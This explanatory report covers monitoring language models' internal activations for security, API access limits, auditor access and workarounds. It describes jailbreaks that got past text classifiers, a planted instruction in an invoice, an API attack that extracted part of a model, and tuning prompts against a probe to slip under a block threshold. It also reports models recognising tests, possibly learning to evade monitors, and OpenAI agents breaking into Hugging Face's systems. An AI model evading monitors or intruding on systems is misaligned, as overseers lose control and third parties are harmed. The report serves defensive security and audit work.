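# Practical obstacles to monitoring a language model's internal activations for security: access, data volume and the writing of detections

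## What it means to monitor a model from the inside

Activation monitoring is the practice of reading a language model's internal numbers while the model runs and using them to detect misuse or other dangerous behaviour. A language model produces text in small pieces, and for each piece it computes large arrays of intermediate numbers, called activations, which users normally don't see. Activations depend on a text's meaning as well as its wording, so they are useful for stopping a chat assistant from helping with a cyberattack, or an automated agent from following instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. The basic tool, the linear probe, dates from 2016 and was first used to study neural networks. Commercial services began using it as a live security control much more recently, and most security products for language models still work on text alone.

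### From prompt to answer

Suppose someone types "How do I rob a bank?" into a chat assistant. The serving software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. With a typical vocabulary, this prompt becomes seven tokens, one for each of the six words and one for the question mark. The software also adds a few tokens to mark where the user's turn starts and ends. The model stores a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary, and it begins by looking up the vectors for the tokens in the prompt. The length of these vectors is the model's width. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a width of 7,168, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines.

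The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A small model may have 24 of them; Kimi K3 has 93, by the count in LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Each layer performs two operations at every token position. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, weighted by how relevant each one is. At "bank", for instance, attention can bring in information from "rob", so that the vector there comes to represent the target of a robbery and not the side of a river. The second operation, a feed-forward network, transforms each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vector it received:

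new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so it is the one place where the results of all earlier layers are available together. An activation is the vector for one token at one point in the network, such as the residual stream at "bank" after layer 12. Most current models use this simple sum, but Kimi K3 uses a variant that combines vectors from several depths.

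Serving a model has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. After the last layer, the vector at the final position yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one token to start the answer. In decode, the model runs that token through all the layers to produce the next one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes through the network, each of which produces a new set of activations.

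A monitor can act in either phase. When prefill ends, the activations for the entire prompt exist and the user has received nothing, so a monitor that reads them can stop the answer before it begins. During decode, a monitor can score each new token and cut the answer off partway. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, explained on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World* that models often settle on words several tokens before writing them. The activation vector at one position may therefore carry information about words that have not yet appeared.

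### Where a text monitor sits and where a probe sits

A text monitor checks only the text going into and out of the model. Carl Hurd, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security start-up Starseer, divided the text monitors on the market into two types in a March 2026 talk at [un]prompted, a conference for AI security practitioners. Host-based tools run on the machine that handles the prompts and intercept them through the operating system's tracing facilities. Network-based tools, often sold as prompt firewalls, inspect requests on their way to the model provider. Both types use pattern matching, input clean-up, or a second language model as a judge. Model developers also run their own text monitors, which check prompts before they enter the model and answers as they come out.

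The fullest written account of Hurd's talk is *Glass-Box Security*, a set of third-party notes based on a transcript and the slides. Hurd has a commercial interest in the subject, since Starseer offers a platform for inspecting AI models and their behaviour. He argued that text tools cover only about five of the roughly ten stages a prompt passes through. That count is a weak measure of what the tools miss, because a harmful request that is obvious from its text only has to be caught at one stage. The case for looking inside the model rests on harmful requests that are not obvious from their text.

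A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for one behaviour or concept. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard version, a logistic regression on the activations of a single layer. Its formula is short:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. A probe on one layer of a model as wide as Kimi K3 has 7,168 weights and one constant, while the model uses 104 billion parameters for every token. A probe becomes a detector once someone adds a threshold and a response, for example "above 0.9, stop the answer and send the conversation to a reviewer".

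A probe adds little computation because it is small and reuses activations the model has already computed to produce its answer. A language model acting as judge has to process the whole conversation again. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge about as capable as the monitored model can double the cost of the service.

### Why a direction can stand for a concept

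A probe of this kind works only if the concept lies along a direction in activation space. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with a toy model whose activations have three entries. A researcher feeds the model many texts about cats, averages the activations and gets [0.8, 0, 0.35]. An arrow from the origin to that point is a candidate for the "cat direction". The researcher then checks how closely the activation vector for a new text lines up with the arrow. Cosine similarity, a standard measure, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The vector [0.7, 0.1, 0.4] has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the cat direction, and [0.1, 0.9, 0] has one of about 0.10. In a real model, the researcher would also subtract the average for ordinary text, because otherwise the arrow would mostly reflect what all texts have in common.

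The way layers exchange information is a reason to expect this arrangement. A layer passes on a result by adding a vector to the residual stream, and a later layer reads it largely through weighted sums of the stream's entries, which is the same operation that a linear probe performs. Later layers can easily use information that lies along a consistent direction, so training tends to produce such directions. A space with 7,168 dimensions also has room for 7,168 exactly perpendicular directions and vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, so one vector can carry many concepts at once with little interference.

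Researchers have observed this regularity, but nothing guarantees it for a given concept. Astral Codex Ten notes that the quality of a direction depends on the examples used to find it, and that a model may represent cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor along different directions. A probe built from the first kind of text could then miss the others. Researchers also disagree about how neatly models separate concepts. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, reviews a dispute in which Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most single neurons in large models have one main function, against a widespread view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. A probe can work under either view, because it combines thousands of entries and only needs harmful and harmless cases to fall on different sides of a line.

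For security work, it is harder to establish what the direction stands for. A concept can be present in a text without any intention to act on it. A novelist, a bank's security manager and a robber may all ask about bank robbery, and the activations don't record who is typing. Kramár and colleagues likewise note that harmful prompts about cyberattacks closely resemble common and valuable requests from defenders. When practitioners speak of reading a model's "intent", they are reading a score for how strongly a topic or kind of request figures in the computation.

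### What a security team wants from it

A security team's first goal is to catch a harmful request whatever form it takes. In Hurd's example, "How do I rob a bank?" contains no word that a filter could block without also blocking many innocent questions, but the activation it produces should line up with a direction for illegality. The abstract of his talk, in Thinkst's *Glass-Box Security* (2026), proposes replacing fragile pattern filters with "semantic tripwires".

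Attackers disguise requests in ways that defeat text monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that got past an earlier generation of Anthropic's text classifiers. One scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble and answer it. The other used metaphor. An illustrative prompt asks how to make "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", a riddle about making hydrochloric acid, and the model answers in the same metaphors. A classifier that reads only the answer gets text that resembles a poem. But to give a useful answer, the model has to work out what the riddle refers to, and that step should leave a trace in the activations.

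The argument is plausible, but better text monitors also close part of the gap. Anthropic's first remedy was a text classifier that reads each answer together with the question that prompted it. Testers paid to break the older system had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, about one in 53,000. Against the new classifier they found two in 226,000, or one in 113,000, although with only two finds the size of the improvement is uncertain. Anthropic added probes later. Probes are useful partly because they make different mistakes from text classifiers. *Activation Monitoring* found that the errors of the two were uncorrelated, and Cunningham and colleagues got stronger protection from both together than from either alone.

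Translation and encoding pose a similar problem. Ameisen describes models as representing general concepts, and if a concept is general enough, the same request in French and English should produce activations pointing in similar directions. One probe could then cover both. A team would still have to test each language and encoding, since the probe may miss a concept wherever the model fails to recognise it. Determined attackers can also still get past a monitor that reads activations. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes internal states as much harder to manipulate than a model's final output, but Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

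A second aim concerns agents, which are models that work in a loop of calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action. Each result brings in outside text, some of which may be hostile. Suppose an agent is summarising invoices, and one contains a hidden line telling it to send the customer list to an outside address (a prompt injection). The agent has permission to send email, so the action by itself may look normal. Hurd said a team could look for a change in the agent's purpose by comparing activations before and after the new content arrives. A score for data theft that is near zero while the agent reads the task and jumps once it has read the invoice would show that its purpose had changed and which document caused the change.

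The essay *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring* describes classifiers that read activations in two families of open-weight models just before a tool call, and estimate whether the agent needs the tool and how risky the call is. It does not claim that these classifiers would have caught the real incident of agent deception that prompted the essay. The before-and-after comparison also misses a case raised in questions to Hurd. If an operator gives an agent an illegitimate task from the start, there is no shift to detect, and the protection has to come from limits on what the agent may do.

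Both aims assume that activations hold information missing from the text, and there is direct evidence that they do. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports on an Anthropic tool that turns activations into written descriptions. In one test, the model Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and declined. It never wrote that the situation might be staged, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs more than five percent of the time that the model recognised a test, though in most of them the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned it.

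### The obstacles practitioners name

Hurd listed four barriers to using any of this in production. The first is access. Claude, GPT and Gemini do not expose activations through their APIs, so a company that rents one of these models receives only text. Hurd concluded that organisations serious about security need to run models on infrastructure they control. For those that cannot, he suggested monitoring the activations of a smaller open-weight model as it reads the same text. Access is a barrier only for customers, because the developer of a closed model can read every activation the model produces.

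The second barrier is data volume. Hurd's example was a 24-layer model that the notes call GPT-OPT-20B, probably OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. He put its activations at about 4 megabytes for the first token and about 10 terabytes for a full context window, the longest text the model can take in. No security team could store that much for every conversation. His remedy is to read only the residual stream at the few layers that best predict the concept in question.

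Hurd's third barrier is that detections are hard to write. A security engineer can read a rule that blocks a known malicious web address, see why it fired and correct it, but can't do the same with a list of 7,168 weights. The people who know how to produce such a list are mostly machine-learning researchers who have never worked through a queue of security alerts. Hurd wants engineers to write rules about named concepts and let the software handle the underlying math.

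The last barrier is that detection rules do not carry over from one deployment to another. An agent that cleans up old files will score high for file deletion all day, but the same score would be alarming in a customer-service assistant. Directions are also specific to a model. Hurd did not claim that a score of 0.87 for file deletion means the same thing in Llama as in Claude. He offered no general threshold and said that each model needs its own measurements. An organisation that owns the model and the machines it runs on avoids the access problem but still faces this one.

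Several companies nevertheless run activation monitors in production. Anthropic uses probes on Claude, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*. Google DeepMind uses them on Gemini. Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, uses probes from Goodfire, which described the work in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025).

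## What frontier model APIs return, and why they withhold activations

A company that rents a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google uses it through an API, which lets the company's software send a prompt and receive a response. The company can monitor only what the provider includes in that response.

### What a request returns

A frontier model API returns mainly text. If the customer has given the model tools, the response may also contain a tool call, which names a function and its inputs for the customer's software to run. OpenAI's API reference does not list activations among the further items a customer can request, which include the sources behind a web search, the output of code the model ran, log-probabilities for the answer's tokens and an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning.

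Of the data these APIs return, log-probabilities come closest to a view of the model's internal state. Each is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave a token, so 0.5 becomes −0.69 and 0.01 becomes −4.61. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, one user posted a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The log-probabilities of those tokens show how strongly the model favored each one, but they are weak evidence of the model's purpose. For example, an agent about to email a customer list to a stranger may assign a high probability to every token in the address.

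Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes how this reasoning helps a model plan, choose tools and compare alternatives. It is text, not activations, but monitoring it could still reveal a good deal. OpenAI offers customers a summary of the reasoning. Its hosted models will not return the raw version "for the time being", according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to serving its open-weight models. Anyone who runs those open-weight models can read all of their reasoning. OpenAI also provides an encrypted copy of the reasoning for customers who don't want it to store their conversations. Their software holds this copy between turns and sends it back, but can't read it.

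Neither Anthropic's API nor Google's Gemini API gives customers activations. Anthropic's API returns reasoning in "thinking blocks". A customer whose model uses tools must send these blocks back with each tool result, according to *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'*, a page in the documentation for LiteLLM, which is software that connects to several providers. Google's API has offered summaries of reasoning and, for some models, log-probabilities.

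### How token scores gave away part of a model

None of the three companies appears to have published a reason for withholding activations. OpenAI has explained why it keeps its models' architecture and raw reasoning secret. Outsiders have to infer the reasons for withholding activations from those explanations and from how the technology works.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for not describing the architecture. Both reasons would also apply to activations if activations revealed facts about the model. There is good evidence that even much less informative data can reveal such facts. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that ordinary API customers could work out a model's width and extract most of the information in its last layer.

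The method exploits the step just before a model picks a token, when it turns its final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W · g

Here g is the final vector, of length h, the model's width. W is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and z is the resulting list of logits. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the first LLaMA models had widths between 4,096 and 8,192. The vector g therefore determines a much longer list of logits.

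For example, suppose a toy model has a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens. One prompt produces the logits (3, 1, 4, 7, 2), another produces (1, 2, 3, 4, −1), and a third produces their sum, (4, 3, 7, 11, 1). Every later list will also be a weighted sum of the first two, because the model computes all five logits from only two numbers. An attacker who counts the linearly independent lists learns that the width is two.

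Real logits contain rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point at which new lists stopped adding anything larger than noise. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of independent lists rose with each query until it levelled off at 2,048. The method was exact or off by one for five of the six open models they tried. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the model's width of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

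A standard matrix factorisation of the same lists also recovers the last layer's weight matrix W, multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. The recovered weights are correct except for an unknown linear change of coordinates.

OpenAI's API did not return full lists of logits. It returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a "logit bias" to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. An attacker could combine the two features. A large bias B on four unlikely tokens pushed them into the top five, next to the token that normally came first. With that token as a reference, R, the attacker could recover the original gap for each boosted token i from the log-probabilities y:

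z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

If the bias is 20 and the API returns −0.5 for the boosted token and −4.5 for the reference, the boosted token scores 4 above the reference. Subtracting the bias gives 4 − 20 = −16, so without the bias the token would have scored 16 below the reference. Each query gave four such values, and the attacker repeated the process over many tokens and prompts.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models:

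| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers ran the full extraction only on ada and babbage and deleted the data afterwards.

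OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. As one defence, the researchers suggested refusing any request that both uses a logit bias and asks for log-probabilities, since combining the two makes the attack about ten times cheaper. OpenAI had already made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from getting scores for the prompt's own tokens by combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt.

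Even if an API hides all log-probabilities, an attacker can work out a token's logit by raising the bias on that token until the model picks it and noting how much bias was needed. The best attack of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the attack the researchers used on OpenAI's models.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the layers behind it. But the episode shows that providers will remove a useful feature to protect a small part of a model, and activations expose far more than log-probabilities do.

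### How much more activations would reveal

If an API returned the final vector g, an attacker could find the model's width from a single response by counting the vector's entries, whereas finding the width of ada from log-probabilities took up to two million queries. The attacker could also recover the last layer in the model's own coordinates, because the scrambling arises only when g is hidden.

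The deeper layers are the greater concern. Carlini and colleagues could not extract them because each layer transforms its input non-linearly, and an attacker who sees only the end of the stack cannot work backwards through dozens of such steps. A customer who received the residual stream after every layer would see each layer's input and output, and could then train a copy of each layer separately.

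A standard layer with a width of 4,096 has about 200 million weights. Each token supplies 4,096 output numbers for that layer, so about 49,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, provide as many equations as there are unknown weights. Non-linear equations usually take far more data than this minimum, and small errors in each copied layer would build up across the model. Carlini and colleagues did not test such an attack, so its difficulty is uncertain, but it should still be much easier than copying a model from its text.

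To monitor a model, a customer needs only a probe's score for each token, rather than the 7,168 activation values it is calculated from. A provider could compute the score on its own machines and return only that.

Even if it returned only probe scores, a provider would have to cap the number of probes. A customer free to choose a probe's weights could submit 7,168 probes, each picking out one entry of the activation vector, and reconstruct the whole vector from the scores. Carlini and colleagues considered a similar cap on logit-bias queries and noted that attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. To catch them, a provider has to pool records from all its users, which creates a privacy risk. The danger of copying is therefore a strong reason to withhold the activations of every layer, but a much weaker reason to refuse customers a few scores.

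### Rivals, attackers and shared machines

A competitor can benefit from a model without its exact weights through distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) describes how this can transfer a large model's knowledge to a much smaller one. When OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as a reason for hiding their raw reasoning. The software developer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train on reasoning it had paid to develop. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he objected that the policy hid key details of how a model had handled his prompts.

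It is reasonable to infer that the same motive applies to activations. An answer's text gives a rival one token to imitate at each position. An activation adds thousands of numbers that reflect what the larger model had worked out by that point, and a developer can train a smaller model to reproduce them. Withholding activations slows a rival but doesn't stop it, because distillation also works on text alone.

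Activations could also help people who want to get past a provider's safeguards. Carlini and colleagues took OpenAI's reference to safety in the GPT-4 report to mean roughly that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. No provider seems to have publicly applied this point to activations, but an attacker could collect activations for a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts and train a probe on them. This probe would probably resemble the provider's own. If the provider blocks any request that scores above 0.9, someone who sees only whether a request was blocked can't tell that a new wording has lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.95. With their own probe, the attacker can see the improvement, keep that wording and look for the next one.

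This objection is serious for open access but weaker for access limited to vetted customers. The attacker would have to send every trial prompt through the API to get its activations, so the provider's monitoring would cover the whole series, and the provider could close the account. The objection does not apply to open-weight models, since attackers already have everything they need.

Privacy may be another reason providers withhold activations, though outsiders can only infer this. An inference server processes tokens from many customers in one batch, so vectors from unrelated conversations lie next to each other in memory. A fault in the code that exports activations could send one company's vectors to another. Because text can be reconstructed from activations, that would be as bad as leaking the prompts. Providers already face this risk with text, since they have to return each answer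 to the right customer from the same shared machines. Exporting activations would add another place where the error could occur, and each error could leak much more data.

Finally, an interface that returns activations would be hard to keep stable. When a provider replaces a model, most of a customer's software keeps working because the new model still returns text. But probes are specific to one model, so every customer's probes would stop working on the same day. Smaller changes could affect probes too. Providers typically store the weights of large models at a reduced precision of 4 or 8 bits, and a change in precision slightly alters the activations.

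A provider would have to keep old models running, or warn customers and give them time to retrain. It would also have to send much more data. At two bytes per entry, one layer of a model as wide as Kimi K3 produces about 14 kilobytes for a token that takes up a few bytes as text. No provider in this debate seems to have mentioned this burden, but it may matter as much as the security risks, because it remains even when the customer is entirely trustworthy.

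### The case for giving auditors more

The public debate about access to model internals mostly concerns auditors, who check a developer's safety claims, rather than paying customers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers will miss too much. Auditors with access to a model's weights and activations can mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches an answer, and retrain it to bring out abilities it does not normally show. The paper also calls for information about how a developer trains and deploys a model, including the results of internal tests.

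Recent models have strengthened this argument, because they often recognise a test and may behave differently once it is over. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to recognise one in the blackmail scenario. In May, Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, concluded that outside evaluators needed deeper access for this reason. A month later METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reasoned about its test environment. METR warned that further training might simply teach models to evade the systems that monitor them. It said that an ordinary pre-release test cannot check for this, because the check requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

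*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats text access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that text access works for any kind of model, shows how the system behaves in practice, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues, since an audit can use more than the minimum access. The disagreement is over which situations justify the extra risk. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) is more critical of text-only evaluation, comparing it to biology without a microscope.

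Developers withhold this access in large part because they worry about security. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes many providers as hesitant because outside access is in tension with the security of their proprietary models. Apollo Research, some of whose staff worked on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* by Casper and colleagues, proposed two remedies in its summary of that paper. Auditors could work with the weights in a secure room, as governments do with classified documents, or analyze a model's internals through software that prevents them from copying anything.

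A secure room doesn't help a company that needs to check thousands of live requests an hour. Software that lets outsiders run an analysis without seeing the underlying numbers is more promising, because a customer could run a probe this way.

Other proposals base the level of access on need. Most evaluations would use text or limited extra information, but auditors could inspect a model's internals if its abilities had increased sharply or if a decision to release it depended on the evaluation's result.

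The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also contains terms for evaluators, including one about time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes the code as describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Time can matter as much as depth of access. Apollo, for example, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. The 20-day term protects evaluators but doesn't entitle a business that rents a model to its activations.

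### OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors

OpenAI has publicly gone further in this direction than any other frontier developer, following a security failure. In July 2026, its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated, spending a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Outside testers had worked with early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, but mostly to measure the models' capabilities before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished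 model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which promised "deep access" to internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, depending on the task, this could include saved versions of a model from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring records and conversations with staff.

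The four organisations have different jobs. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect it. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample versions of the model from that run, along with transcripts and monitoring records.

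Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to examine the tests that OpenAI uses to judge its models' alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning, which API customers do not get. Goodfire has the task closest to activation monitoring. Its researchers will use its software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models and to monitor training runs, according to passages of the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of them.

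Critics objected that this was much less than Altman had promised. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

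The assessors have some protection against being used for publicity. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work is essential to the agreement. Transluce will report which requests for further access OpenAI approved and which it declined.

The limits soon led to a public quarrel. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI had offered and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders can't easily judge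 who is right. Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible assessment, as EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Even if OpenAI granted everything the assessors want, its customers would still not be able to monitor activations. The assessors study selected models and training records, on OpenAI's premises or equipment, for a few weeks or months. They then write a report, from which OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential material. A company whose agent has just read a hostile invoice needs a score for that request before the agent sends its next email. The monitor therefore has to run inside the service processing the request, and the company has to be able to set the threshold and decide what happens when the score exceeds it.

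Apollo is asking whether a model would work against OpenAI, while the customer wants to know whether a stranger has taken control of an agent that is otherwise working properly. If the assessors found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and OpenAI fixed them, customers would be better protected against the dangers OpenAI has chosen to look for. They still couldn't add a detector for a danger that matters only to their own business.

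## What to do when the activations are out of reach

A company that wants activation monitoring but relies on a closed model has five options. They differ mainly in how close the monitor gets to the computation that produces the answer.

| Option | What the monitor can see | Money and delay | Model quality | What the company must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an open-weight model | Every activation of the working model | GPUs and engineers; little delay | Behind the best closed models | The downloaded weights and its own staff |
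| Rent an open-weight model from a host with monitors | Whatever the host's monitors score | Usage fees; little delay | Behind the best closed models | The host, its detectors and its staying in business |
| Add a proxy model | The proxy's activations on the visible text | One pass through a small model; a fraction of a second, or none if it runs in parallel | Best available | That the proxy understands what the closed model understands |
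| Get scores from the closed model's provider | A few numbers from the working model | No known price, as the main APIs return no such scores; little delay | Best available | The provider's detectors and its reporting |
| Use text monitors alone | The visible text | From almost nothing for a filter to several cents and seconds for a frontier model as judge | Best available | That harm shows in the text |

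### Running an open-weight model

A company that hosts its own model can read every activation, but the best downloadable models are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. The difference hardly matters for summarising invoices but may matter a good deal for an agent that works alone on difficult code.

The hardware is expensive because a model this large needs several GPUs. A trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each fill 500 gigabytes, which is too much for one GPU, so the inference server has to split the model over several. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes running Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model of that size, on a machine with eight GPUs. While saving activations from one layer, the machine processed 14,000 tokens a second, or about 1.2 billion a day. That figure covers prefill only, and a live service would handle fewer because it also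 has to generate answers.

At an assumed $3 per GPU per hour, a machine with eight GPUs costs about $210,000 a year to rent, and a service that has to survive a hardware fault needs two machines. A company with light traffic would also pay for idle GPUs, which it could avoid by using an API that charges by the token. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on a single GPU, but it is much further behind the best closed models than the larger model is.

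Self-hosting also means losing the provider's monitoring. Anthropic and Google run their own probes on Claude and Gemini, but downloaded weights come with no monitoring, so the company has to build its own. It also has to trust that nobody has trained the model to have a hidden behaviour that its probes weren't designed to find. The company could self-host only the agents that handle customer data and use a closed model for the rest of its work.

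### Renting an open-weight model with monitors

A company that hosts models can supply both the GPUs and the monitors. Goodfire, for instance, offers monitors on Baseten, one such host. The customer then depends on the host to keep offering the monitors, and the first public service of this kind did not last.

Balsam and colleagues at Goodfire launched that service, Ember, in December 2024. It ran Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B and gave customers access to "features", which are patterns of activity that a second network extracts from the residual stream. Features often match a recognisable concept, and customers could build classifiers from their scores. In one example, a decision tree judged the sentiment of financial texts with 75 percent accuracy using three features, including "partial ownership stakes" and "business expansion". Customers could also have the service strengthen the model's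 refusal feature whenever it detected an attempt to get round the safeguards.

Goodfire withdrew the public API in 2026. A customer with detectors on Ember could not simply move them to another host, because the features were specific to those two models and to the networks Goodfire used to extract them. Goodfire had said at the launch that it would publish the networks, which would let a customer rebuild the detectors on its own machines. Goodfire now sells Silico, a platform for understanding and debugging models, and its *Build AI models the way you write software* invites customers to request access. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes Silico as a research platform that costs $1,000 a month. Goodfire also works directly with customers on monitors that run while a model is in use.

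Researchers can also use a shared service that keeps large open-weight models loaded, including Llama 3.1 405B. *NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, describes this service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), and its programming library, NNsight. A researcher writes a short program that names the activations to read and the calculation to perform on them. NNsight turns the program into a graph of operations, and NDIF carries these out during the model's computation, across all the GPUs that hold the model. NDIF returns only the values the researcher marked for saving, so a probe can run next to the model and send back one number instead of thousands.

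Sharing a loaded model also saves time. On a researcher's own cluster, set-up time grows almost in proportion to the model's size, because the machine has to load the weights first. NDIF suits experiments better than live products, but a company could use it to test whether a detector works on a large model before paying for hardware.

### Letting a proxy model read the traffic

Hurd's workaround for closed models was to place a smaller open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1, alongside the closed one as a proxy. The proxy can run in line, so that nothing proceeds until it has scored the text, or in parallel, in which case an alert may arrive after the answer. According to the notes in *Glass-Box Security*, Hurd offered no evidence that activations in one model predict the behaviour of another. The security company Zenity has built a classifier on a small open model, and research published since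 Hurd's talk tests parts of the idea.

The company's software would copy every piece of text to the proxy: the user's request, each tool result, and the closed model's answers and tool calls. The proxy processes all of this as input, including the closed model's answers, without having to generate any text. The whole exchange therefore goes through in prefill, and any number of probes can score the resulting activations.

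This makes a proxy cheap to run. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a similar pass at 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call for four small open models on a single GPU. At the midpoint of that range, a million calls take about 44 GPU-hours, or roughly $130 at $3 an hour.

The proxy computes everything from its own weights and the text it reads, so it can't reveal anything about a conversation that isn't already in the text the company has. In that sense it is an unusual kind of text monitor. This limit matters little for two of the main threats. A request for help with a cyberattack is harmful whichever model reads it, and any capable model can find an instruction hidden in an invoice.

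#### Reading another model's calls

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of a proxy. They studied programs that fill a prompt template with several inputs, such as a user's question and a retrieved document, and asked which inputs the model had used to produce its output. The answer matters for security because it lets the software block a tool call if, for example, an email address in the call came from an untrusted invoice.

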